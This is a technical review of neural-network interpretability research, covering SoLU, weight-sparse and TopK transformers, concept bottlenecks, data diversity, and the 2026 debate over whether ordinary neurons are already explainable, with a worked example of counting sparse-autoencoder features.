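Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the nonlinear function in a transformer's MLP blocks. ReLU acts on each neuron separately. Their replacement, SoLU, makes each neuron's activation depend on the whole layer. If $x_i$ is the weighted sum that neuron $i$ computes, its activation is

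$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i \cdot \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

The fraction, called the softmax, divides a total of 1 among the neurons, with most going to those with the largest sums. In a layer of four neurons, the sums (4, 0, 0, 0) become about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), so a single strong neuron keeps 95% of its value. The sums (1, 1, 0, 0) become about (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0), so a weaker pattern spread over two neurons loses almost two thirds of its value. This pushes training toward putting each feature in one neuron.

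SoLU alone seemed to make neurons much more interpretable, but models using it performed only as well as ordinary models 30–50% smaller. To fix this, the researchers followed SoLU with layer normalisation, which subtracts the average activation and divides by the standard deviation. With this change, models with up to 50 billion weights performed about as well as ordinary models of the same size.

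To measure the gain, some of the researchers rated neurons without knowing which model each came from. They spent one or two minutes per neuron on passages where it fired strongly, and called it interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of the strongest firings. In models with 1 to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to about 60%. In the largest model, with 64 layers, it rose only from 33% to 42%, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 60 neurons per model. A 16-layer model with the extra normalisation but no SoLU scored about halfway between the other two 16-layer models, so SoLU may not account for the whole gain.

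The normalisation also undermines the result. It rescales every set of activations to the same overall size, so the two examples above become about (1.7, −0.6, −0.6, −0.6) and (1, 1, −1, −1). The weak mixture then influences the next layer as much as the strong single neuron does. The raters looked at activations from before this step, where the mixture would have looked like faint background. The normalisation cancels the softmax's denominator, so the network would give the same outputs if SoLU were just $x_i e^{x_i}$.

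One of the researchers checked for hidden mixtures in a neuron that responds to "left" and "right" by sorting about a thousand examples by whether they fitted that description. Among weak activations, unrelated examples were much more common after the normalisation than before it. The check was informal and not blinded, but the result is what one would expect if mixtures were passing through the normalisation.

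Elhage and colleagues call SoLU a double-edged sword because it makes some features easier to study and others harder. They later added a note that they had become more pessimistic about their ratings, because the ratings covered only strong firings, which SoLU favours, and a neuron with one meaning when it fires strongly can have several when it fires weakly. Their results provide some circumstantial evidence for superposition, since performance fell when SoLU suppressed mixtures and recovered when normalisation let them through.

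### Sparse weights

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, restricted the connections between neurons. After each training step, they kept the weights furthest from zero in each table of weights and set the rest to zero. During training, they reduced the share of weights they kept from 100% to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They also limited activations, but less strictly, allowing about a quarter to be nonzero.

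With so few nonzero weights, each neuron can read from and write to only a few dimensions of the residual stream. The stream's axes are also no longer arbitrary, because rotating them would make many more weights nonzero, which the training procedure prevents. Both single neurons and single dimensions of the stream can therefore become meaningful.

The researchers judged the models mainly by the size of their circuits, which are parts of the network that can perform a task by themselves. They wrote 20 small tasks about Python code, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a program searched for the smallest set of nodes that still performed well when every other node was frozen at its average activation. The nodes include neurons, attention channels, and the points where layers read from or write to the residual stream. Circuits in the sparse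 models had about 16 times fewer connections than circuits in dense models that predicted code equally well.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine connections. One early neuron fires on both kinds of quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines the closing mark.

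A second circuit led to a testable prediction. The model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text to determine how many brackets should close a list. If so, a very long list should dilute the average and cause the model to miss that the list is nested. The full model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is stronger evidence than a diagram of the circuit, because the circuit predicted behaviour that the researchers had not used to find it.

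Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than equally capable dense ones, both to train and to run. Making a model of a given size sparser also makes it less capable. Adding more weights while keeping the number of nonzero ones fixed made models more capable and their circuits smaller, but the researchers had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable. They don't expect the method to produce a frontier model.

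Many nodes still have several meanings, especially in circuits for harder tasks. Some nodes in the string circuit kept a single meaning across all the training text, but others did not.

### Small circuits that mislead

A small circuit may also misrepresent the network. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained sparse models on simple stories and mostly reproduced the finding that their circuits are smaller. Drori then used the search program to look for a circuit that performs a nonsense task, continuing a sentence with "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. The program found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with more than 95% accuracy, although there was no reason for the model to have learned the task. A sensible version of the task needed about 10 nodes.

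In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. The search for circuits used only sentences in which the two people had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. Many circuits did this, and failed when both people had the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of those same-gender sentences, so it must have used a different method. Drori attributes the circuits' failures to the search method and draws no conclusion about sparse training itself. Drori's search also differed in setting unused nodes to zero instead of their average, which gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful.

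Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoid the search for circuits by testing one weight at a time on ordinary text:

1. Set the weight to zero and find the tokens where the model's predictions change most.
2. Have a language model write a short rule for where the weight matters, such as "after a verb of speaking".
3. Restore the weight only where the rule applies, then only where it doesn't, and measure how much of the damage each repairs.

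A good rule repairs most of the damage in the first case and little in the second. The score is the smaller of the first share repaired and 1 minus the second, so shares of 0.9 and 0.2 give a score of 0.8. A weight counts as interpretable if its best rule scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of all tokens. The last column below is the strictest because it requires a reliably high average over ten new samples of text.

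| Model | Same text as the rule | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao's sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, which share an architecture and training text. The percentages cover only nonzero weights in MLP layers, so zeros don't inflate them. Sparse models have more weights with large individual effects, which are easier to measure, but they still scored higher when Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim compared weights with similar effects.

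Sparse training seems to make single weights easier to explain, but at least 85% of the weights left in the sparse models have no short rule that works reliably. A rule also describes only where a weight matters, not what it does there.

Removing weights after ordinary training takes less compute but may not have the same benefit. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, removed 70% or 90% of the weights from image transformers and then retrained them to recover accuracy. The remaining connections formed more clearly separated groups, but the set of nodes needed to recognise one class grew slightly, from about 15.0% of all nodes to 15.7%. These sets contained three to nine times fewer weights only because the whole network did. The study doesn't show whether it matters when weights are removed, because its networks process images and were much less sparse than Gao's.

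*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) also starts from an already trained model, but makes its attention patterns sparse while preserving its prediction loss. It warns against treating the resulting circuits as complete explanations.

### Sparse activations

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) builds the TopK rule from SAEs into the language model, so only eight neurons in each MLP layer can fire on a token. Each layer has 8,192 neurons, which is 32 times the width of the residual stream instead of the usual four times.

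The researchers scored neurons with a form of detection. GPT-4o mini described each neuron, then used its description to classify 20 new passages, half of which activated the neuron. The table gives the average accuracy over 100 random neurons per model; chance accuracy is 0.5.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, narrowest | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
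| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Sparse | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

The third row matters because a wider layer can represent more features without superposition, so its neurons could be easier to explain even without TopK. The dense models' scores rise with width, which accounts for about a third of the sparse model's 0.30 lead over the narrowest dense model. The remaining 0.20 is a better estimate of TopK's effect.

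The second row shows the cost. The sparse model needs eight times as many neurons as a dense model that predicts text equally well. Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models with different widths and numbers of active neurons, and found that the loss roughly follows

$$L = 1.696\,M^{-0.038}\,K^{-0.015}$$

where $M$ is the layer's width as a multiple of the stream's and $K$ is the number of active neurons. By this formula, going from 64 active neurons to eight raises the loss by about 3%, and making the layer 2.3 times wider cancels the increase. There is a limit to this trade, because the widest layers with eight active neurons had 23% dead neurons, compared with 3.5% in the main model.

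TopK avoids SoLU's problem because it sets suppressed neurons to exactly zero, so later normalisation can't amplify them. But TopK limits only the MLP layers, and the scores don't cover the attention layers.

The models are also tiny, with five layers and a 256-dimensional stream, and were trained only on short children's stories. Their neurons respond to things like planning verbs, loud noises and the moral at the end of a story. The researchers say that features for abstract reasoning or world knowledge are beyond models of this size. SoLU's benefit shrank in the largest model tested, so a good result on a tiny model may not carry over to larger ones.

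These models are useful for testing other methods because researchers know which directions each layer adds to the stream. Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE and a transcoder on one layer. Both had the correct total number of latents and the correct number of active latents. On average, the SAE direction closest to a neuron's true direction had a cosine similarity of 0.465 with it, compared with 0.709 for the transcoder. The SAE did poorly even though the layer's output is the kind of sparse sum that SAEs assume.

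They also trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to copy the sparse layer. Each neuron in the copy combined the roles of roughly 150 sparse neurons, often with unrelated meanings. Compressing a sparse layer can therefore produce polysemantic neurons, as the superposition hypothesis predicts. This doesn't show that ordinary training works by such compression.

### Concepts chosen in advance

If researchers already know which concepts they want, they can train particular neurons to represent them. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes networks that work in two stages. The first predicts concepts that people have labelled, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and the second uses only those predictions to name the species. *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Chen, Bei and Rudin, 2020) describes a layer that removes the correlations between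 its axes, then uses examples of each chosen concept to rotate the axes so that one lines up with each concept. Later layers can also use the other axes, which remain unlabelled.

These features are explainable because people chose the labels before training. That makes them easy to use, and a person can correct a wrong concept and see how the answer changes. But labelling takes work, and researchers can't use such a network to discover concepts that nobody thought to label. They also still need to test whether each neuron matches its label on new data, because the label is only what the neuron was trained to match.

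Other methods shape the features without concept labels. *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and Zhu, 2018) adds a training loss that encourages each filter to respond to one part of one kind of object, and people can name the part afterwards. *QPM* (2025) describes an image classifier that represents each class with a few general features, such as five for a particular type of car. Part of its loss encourages features to focus on different regions of the image. Diverse features aren't automatically explainable, so networks trained with these methods need the same tests as any other network.

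The main problem with concept bottlenecks is leakage, where a concept's value carries information that its name doesn't suggest. Suppose the first stage outputs 0.90 for "red bill" on one red-billed species and 0.99 on another. A person would read both as "the bill is red", but the second stage can use the difference to tell the species apart. The network's output then appears to depend on bill colour when it actually depends on other information carried by that value. Rounding every concept to 0 or 1 removes the difference, but accuracy may fall if the listed concepts don't contain enough information for the task.

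Leakage is harder to avoid in a language model, because no practical list of concepts covers everything needed to write text. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2025) adds unlabelled neurons alongside the labelled ones in models that generate text. The unlabelled neurons could also carry information about the labelled concepts, so the method trains the model to remove that information from them. Even if this works perfectly, the model still depends on the unlabelled neurons for much of what it writes, and people have to explain those neurons in some other way.

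Class labels can also guide training less directly. In *Emergent Hierarchical Monosemantic Neurons from the Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward Algorithm*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) give each broad category of image its own group of neurons. Each group learns to respond strongly to pairs of images from its category and weakly to mixed pairs. The researchers hope its neurons will then pick up distinctions within the category, such as breeds of dog.

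In a module that processes CLIP's image vectors, the neurons' explanations fitted about 83% of the 20 images that activated each neuron most. This score is hard to compare with the others because the researchers chose the neurons whose top images were most alike and didn't check for false alarms on other images. Like an SAE, the module helps explain CLIP without changing CLIP's own neurons. When Tang and colleagues trained whole networks this way, accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, was 75.8%, compared with 87.9% for ordinary training. They didn't report interpretability scores for those networks.

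### More varied training data

The training examples may matter as much as the network's design. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied a network that plays CoinRun, a video game with randomly generated levels in which a character dodges enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin. They propose the diversity hypothesis, that interpretable features tend to arise when, and only when, the training examples are varied enough. They reason that a network trained on a few levels can rely on accidental details of those levels, while a network trained on varied levels has to learn things that apply to all of them, such as what a buzzsaw looks like.

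To test this, they trained networks on seven different numbers of levels, with two networks for each number. Two researchers then judged whether each of eight features per network consistently picked out the same objects and affected the network's predictions in a sensible way. The features were combinations of channels, not single neurons. The table averages the published results over the two networks for each number of levels and, for interpretability, over the two judges as well.

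| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

All the networks completed more than 99% of the levels they had trained on, so the difference between them showed only on new levels. The trend is strong, but the judgements were noisy. For one of the networks trained on 100 levels, one judge called 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The judges could also sometimes guess how many levels a network had trained on, and they stopped rating once they thought the trend was clear. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven".

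They also suggest that only some kinds of variety help. CoinRun varies how objects are arranged but has few visual patterns, and they found interpretable features mainly in the middle layer that detects objects. Adding random textures and noise didn't make the features easier to visualise, perhaps because the network could still play well using simple visual shortcuts.

The hypothesis still seems to lack a direct test on a large modern network. Training on 400 million images gave no advantage in the tests by Zimmermann and colleagues, so more data doesn't seem to be enough by itself. But this result doesn't refute the hypothesis, because the models differed in many ways besides their data, and all of them may have already seen enough variety.

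Even the network trained on varied levels had computation that the researchers' features didn't account for. When the researchers edited its weights to disable the buzzsaw feature, the share of levels it lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%. When they instead left the network unedited and made the buzzsaws invisible, it lost 32.2%, so it must have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws that they hadn't found.

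## Whether ordinary neurons are already explainable

If ordinary training already produces neurons that people can explain, researchers have much less need for SAEs or special training methods. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that ordinary training mostly does this. The essay started a public dispute, and several groups published relevant measurements in November.

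Cammarata and all the researchers behind the follow-up technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, work at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools. Goodfire stands to gain if people believe that networks are readable. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Landymore (2026), in *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think*, lists Altman among the essay's admirers. These interests don't make the claims wrong, but they make checks by outsiders more valuable.

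### Neuron poles and the 90% estimate

Most of the evidence from language models concerns SwiGLU neurons, whose activations can be strongly positive or strongly negative. If $h$ is the residual stream's vector, the activation is

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g \cdot h)\,(u \cdot h)$$

where $g$ and $u$ are the neuron's two lists of weights. SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU that leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. The first factor, called the gate, therefore controls whether the neuron can fire strongly, and the second then sets the sign. If the gate's weighted sum is 3, the first factor is about 2.9, and the activation is 5.7 when the second sum is 2 and −5.7 when it is −2. If the gate's sum is −5, the first factor is about −0.03, so the neuron hardly fires either way.

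A neuron writes one fixed vector multiplied by its activation, so positive and negative activations push the residual stream in opposite directions. Goodfire's researchers explain the two separately.

In a preliminary audit of the open language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and researchers don't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. By contrast, the OpenAI project that Cammarata started in 2023 found that about 1.7% of an older model's neurons were interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

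The 90% figure counts poles, so it isn't directly comparable with older figures for whole neurons. If 90% of poles have one job, then between 80% and 90% of neurons have one job at each pole, depending on how often two unclear poles belong to the same neuron. Those neurons may still have two jobs in total. Counting the poles separately is reasonable because they have opposite effects.

Cammarata also warns against putting much weight on the number, because it depends on how weak an activation must be before it is ignored and on what counts as "one thing". For example, one neuron activates strongly on text about the Titanic and more weakly on text about other voyages and steam engines. An automated tool also listed unrelated functions for this neuron, but in many of those cases the next word was "boat". The tool missed this because it used only the preceding text.

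Cammarata examined small samples of neurons more closely and, counting only strong activations, found that about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures. This doesn't mean that each of those neurons had only one function, since a neuron with three related functions would also qualify.

### The cat-and-car neuron

The InceptionV1 neuron that fires for cat faces and the fronts of cars has long been the standard example of a polysemantic neuron. Cammarata now thinks it responds to a shape common to both. Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese press account of Cammarata's essay, describes this interpretation in some detail.

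On this account, the old interpretation was wrong partly because researchers had studied the neuron with synthetic images. The network's training photographs include many cats and dogs, so whiskers and fur appeared in the synthetic images even though the neuron was responding to something else. Cammarata's team made new images while keeping the network's activity close to what real photographs produce. They also looked at what lowers the neuron's activation most.

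The neuron responds to V shapes, including the pointed faces of foxes, jets of flame and the spray from fireboats. Round faces, balls and wheels have the opposite effect. Because InceptionV1 uses ReLU, these round shapes switch the neuron off, so it doesn't represent them as a second feature.

"V shapes" is a better explanation than "cats and cars" because it is shorter and covers firings that "cats and cars" misses. But these examples mainly show recall. To measure precision, someone would have to collect pictures of many kinds of V shape, such as open books and mountain valleys, and count how many activate the neuron.

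Cammarata also rejects the best-known example of superposition in a real network. *Zoom In* described a car detector in InceptionV1 whose output spread over several neurons that seemed to detect dogs. Cammarata and Chris Olah, who had found this circuit in 2019, thought the network stored "car" in a combination of dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says no later neuron reads that combination. According to Leiphone, the supposed dog neurons respond to symmetrical things facing the camera, which can be dogs or cars.

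Cammarata never saw another circuit of this kind and knows of no published example. If the new reading is right, the most famous illustration of the superposition hypothesis no longer supports it. Superposition could still occur in other networks, especially language models, which have to represent far more concepts.

### A retrained InceptionV1

When researchers first studied the last layer of InceptionV1, they found almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata blames the network's architecture, which overloaded the later layers, and weak tools, which made those layers seem even less interpretable. Cammarata retrained the network using some of the better methods engineers have since found for helping deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same, and reports that 99–100% of last-layer neurons in the retrained network are easy to interpret.

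Cammarata also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. In the smaller ones, a single neuron responded to many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for particular kinds. We would expect this if small networks merge related concepts, whereas superposition would let them combine unrelated ones.

According to Leiphone, in the most extreme test researchers cut an early layer from 480 neurons to ten and retrained the network from scratch. The layer has no residual stream, so information couldn't bypass the ten neurons. All ten were interpretable, but each covered more than a neuron in the original layer had. For example, one neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles.

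This is good evidence that a network can save space by merging related features, but weaker evidence against superposition in general. The toy model predicts overlap only for features that are rarely active together, whereas curves and round shapes are common in photographs. A fairer test would shrink a layer whose features are rare and specific, such as people's names in a language model.

The results also seem to conflict with the tests by Zimmermann and colleagues, in which newer image networks did no better than InceptionV1. However, those scores were averages over many layers, and Cammarata's claim is about the last layer.

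### Recursive generalization

Cammarata's main alternative to superposition is "recursive generalization". On this view, a neuron starts by detecting one pattern and gradually spreads to related ones, then to patterns related to those. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

Under superposition, features that share a neuron can have nothing in common, whereas under recursive generalization, each new pattern should be close to one that the neuron already responds to.

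However, it is easy to invent a connection after the fact. Leiphone illustrates the idea with a neuron that first responds to yellow rapeseed flowers and eventually to broccoli, by way of yellow objects, round objects and dogs in flower fields. Links this loose could connect almost any two things.

One check is to watch neurons during training to see whether they acquire their patterns in the proposed order. Cammarata reports doing this and finding the same kind of growth everywhere. Another check would be to shuffle patterns between neurons and show both real and shuffled sets to judges who don't know which is which. If the judges can connect the shuffled patterns just as easily, the connections mean very little.

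Even if a chain of this kind is real, it may not give a short explanation of the neuron. Someone who knows how "iy" led to "do it yourself" understands why the same neuron responds to both, but still needs a list to predict when it fires. Recursive generalization would therefore make such neurons less mysterious, but not all of them would be explainable.

### How much the weak activations matter

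Tigges and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In each layer, a router sends every token to a few of many small MLP blocks, called experts. For each token, the researchers kept the strongest activations in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. This raised the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, by 2.9%.

Tigges and colleagues found that a neuron has most of its effect when its activation is in the top or bottom 3% of its range of values on real text. Stronger activations were also easier to describe. Many earlier studies explained strong activations and ignored weak ones, which does less harm if the weak ones barely affect the output.

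A 2.9% rise in loss may still matter. Loss falls slowly as developers spend more on training, so models with slightly different losses can differ noticeably in ability.

The researchers next asked how many roles each neuron has. They traced which earlier neurons caused it to fire and which later neurons used its output, then grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for the vast majority of their effect. For example, one neuron is mainly about Colorado but has a rare second mode for tornadoes.

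Weighting modes by their effect makes sense for describing what a neuron usually does. But an auditor looking for hidden behaviour may care most about the rare modes, which the description "mostly one mode" can leave out.

### Descriptions that predict activations

Tigges and colleagues had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write descriptions of them. They then tested whether the descriptions were good enough to predict, simulate and trigger the neurons' activity.

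In the first test, a judge read a description of a neuron and predicted which passages would activate it. The judge was 95% accurate when the alternatives were random texts, but random texts rarely reveal that a description is too broad. If a neuron fires on mentions of the Titanic, the description "ships" would do about as well as "the Titanic", since few of the alternatives mention ships at all. Passages about other shipwrecks would be a much better test.

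The second test is more demanding. Setting a neuron's activation to zero makes the model's predictions worse, and the researchers measured how much of this damage they could repair by replacing the zero with activations that a judge had simulated from the neuron's description. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the most that their method could repair. If that maximum were 80% of the total damage, for example, the simulation would repair about 58% of the total.

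This measure is more useful than an ordinary simulation score because it weights mistakes by how much they affect the model. If a description misses an activation that doesn't affect the model, its score drops little.

The agents could also write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which would be hard to do with a wrong idea of what a neuron responds to. But the test covers only the strongest activations, so a description can pass it and still fail to explain weaker ones.

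All these results depend on the texts that researchers use. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) suggests trying the descriptions on nonsense, jailbreaks, strings known to make models behave strangely, and tasks whose rules the model has to learn from the prompt. It also proposes, as a baseline, that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. Both proposals are sensible, since one of the main reasons to look inside a model is to anticipate what it will do in unusual situations.

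### Judging neurons by what they write

A neuron that looks polysemantic from the texts that activate it may look simpler from its effect on the model. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in a Llama model that fires on two unrelated questions, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. An automated description based on when the neuron fires doesn't mention "John".

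This neuron adds "John" when its activation is negative, so researchers who looked only at positive activations would miss this role.

Shone and Dunlap, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, estimate that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. They also found that a neuron's output vector keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. If this holds, researchers can compare neurons from different layers without first translating between layers.

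The strength of the 1% figure as evidence against superposition depends on what counts as a contribution. A neuron adds its entire output vector whenever it fires, so if that vector contained two unrelated concepts, the neuron would add both every time. If everything it adds counts, finding only one concept is good evidence that the neuron doesn't mix unrelated concepts. But if only concepts relevant to the current text count, the figure should also be low under superposition, which works best when features that share a neuron rarely occur together.

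They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented related concepts. So a person may be able to interpret each neuron involved in recalling a fact but still have to interpret many of them.

### Larger models use more neurons per token

In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models to see whether Goodfire's sparsity result holds elsewhere. Seventeen of the models were dense, meaning that every token goes through all of the model's MLP neurons. The group allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token.

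In all four families of dense models, the share of neurons needed fell as the models grew. In Google's Gemma 3 family, it fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has about 36 times as many neurons, so it still needed far more of them.

| Family | Model sizes (number of weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
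| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

These numbers are compatible with Cammarata's estimate, because a neuron can have one clear function no matter how many others fire at the same time. But they make it hard to understand a whole prediction by reading neurons. At ten seconds per description, reading the 286,000 descriptions for a single token would take 33 days without a break.

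The counts may be higher than necessary, since the strongest activations aren't always the most important ones. Allowing a fixed percentage rise in loss also sets a stricter limit for better models. If a small model has a loss of 3 and a large one has a loss of 2, a 2.9% rise is 0.087 for the small model but only 0.058 for the large one.

Researchers can also use fewer neurons if they study one behaviour at a time. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAE latents, and used these neurons to trace the circuits behind a model's outputs. A small circuit may explain one answer even when preserving all of the model's predictions takes hundreds of thousands of neurons.

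inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's figure leaves out part of the model. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a "shared expert", which processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it intact. They kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8%. Including the shared expert raises the share to about 18%. If one ranks all the neurons together, the model needs 12% to stay within the same limit.

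The router can also make expert neurons look more selective than they are. For instance, if an expert receives mostly computer code, its neurons will fire mostly on code, whatever they detect. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the researchers grouped the same tokens by similarity, without using the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. They haven't repeated this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token the router receives, so the result may not carry over.

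### Superposition in the residual stream

Linsefors (2026) takes a middle position in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expecting something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons, at least in well-trained models that are using most of their capacity.

Compression is more necessary in the residual stream. By the figures above, the largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million MLP neurons, all writing to a stream with far fewer dimensions, so most of their output vectors have to overlap. Linsefors also argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that correcting the errors probably wouldn't be worthwhile.

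Linsefors's remaining argument draws on VPD, a Goodfire method for breaking a model's weights into components. VPD identified fewer active components in the MLP blocks than there are neurons, which suggests that the blocks have enough neurons for what they compute. However, some components may not have their own neuron, because a network with enough neurons can still mix features across them.

If Linsefors is right, neurons could be easy to explain while the connections between them remain hard to follow. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) describe this second problem in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. To find out how one component affects a later one, researchers multiply what the first writes by what the second reads. Because the residual stream has limited room, the result can be large even if the two components are unrelated. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many such connections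 went unused across millions of tokens because the features at either end never fired together.

Unlike Linsefors and Cammarata, Turner and colleagues describe neurons as polysemantic. But their point about connections doesn't depend on this, since they expect the same interference even between perfectly chosen features.

### Disagreements about facts and about words

Some of the harshest objections concern how much follows from readable neurons. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports three researchers' views. Chris Potts of Stanford University calls the essay little more than a hunch and thinks it doesn't make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center writes that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of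 Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but doesn't think it changes the outlook for interpretability in a major way. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) adds that Nanda thinks the claim stretches the word "readable" too far.

Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% could both be roughly right, because Cammarata is counting neuron poles with a recognisable function, while Hilton is estimating how much of a model's computation anyone understands. A model with a million neurons has hundreds of billions of pairs that might affect each other, and a list of labels is not enough to tell which pairs do. According to *Media Monitor*, Cammarata accepts part of this criticism, saying that some readers have taken the claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

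Researchers also disagree about what should count as one job. Cammarata gives the example of similar idioms in two languages, which one researcher might count as one job and another as two. More data won't settle that choice, but researchers can state their rule before counting and report how the result changes under a different rule. Cammarata thinks the choice matters less than why several things share a neuron.

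That question is factual, and so is whether people outside Goodfire can reproduce the 90% estimate when they choose neurons at random and fix the rule in advance. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to test the estimate. So far, there is fairly good evidence that many neurons respond to related things. The evidence that 90% of them have short, precise explanations is much weaker, because it comes from a preliminary audit whose author says the number depends on the thresholds.

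Researchers can also test whether neurons are useful without settling the definitions. In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activates them and what they output, without training on labelled examples, and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on such examples. Steering a model's behaviour with neurons' output vectors worked about as well as steering it with trained methods.

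## Counting explainable features

Cammarata's 90% estimate depends on which activations researchers ignore and on what they count as one thing. Any count of a network's explainable features depends on similar choices. If the features come from an SAE, the count also depends on the size of the dictionary, which researchers choose before training the SAE.

### A worked count

Suppose researchers train an SAE with 100,000 latents and want to know how many are explainable. They could proceed like this:

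1. **Remove dead latents.** If 30% never fire in ten million tokens, 70,000 remain.
2. **Test a random sample.** They explain and score 200 live latents, and 160 pass. That is 80%, or 56,000 of the 70,000.
3. **Work out the margin of error.** The 95% interval for the share is
$$0.8 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{200}} = 0.8 \pm 0.055$$
which gives about 52,000 to 60,000 latents.
4. **Remove near-duplicates.** If a quarter of the passing latents only repeat others, 42,000 remain.
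5. **Run a random control.** Suppose 60% of the latents from a network with random weights also pass. Then 42,000 of 70,000 live latents would pass even if the network had learned nothing.

Before duplicates are removed, the trained network's pass rate is 20 percentage points higher than the control's, a difference of 14,000 latents. If the control sample also had 200 latents, the interval for that difference runs from about 8,000 to 20,000. The 14,000 isn't a count of learned features, because a trained network's latents can have richer meanings than the control's and still pass equally often. The intervals account for sampling error but not for mistakes by the judge.

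Step 4 requires researchers to compare each sampled latent with the whole dictionary. Comparing the 200 sampled latents only with one another would miss nearly all the duplicates, because a latent's duplicate has only about a 0.3% chance of being in the same sample. Barez and colleagues suggest looking for latents whose decoder directions have a high cosine similarity and checking whether they fire together.

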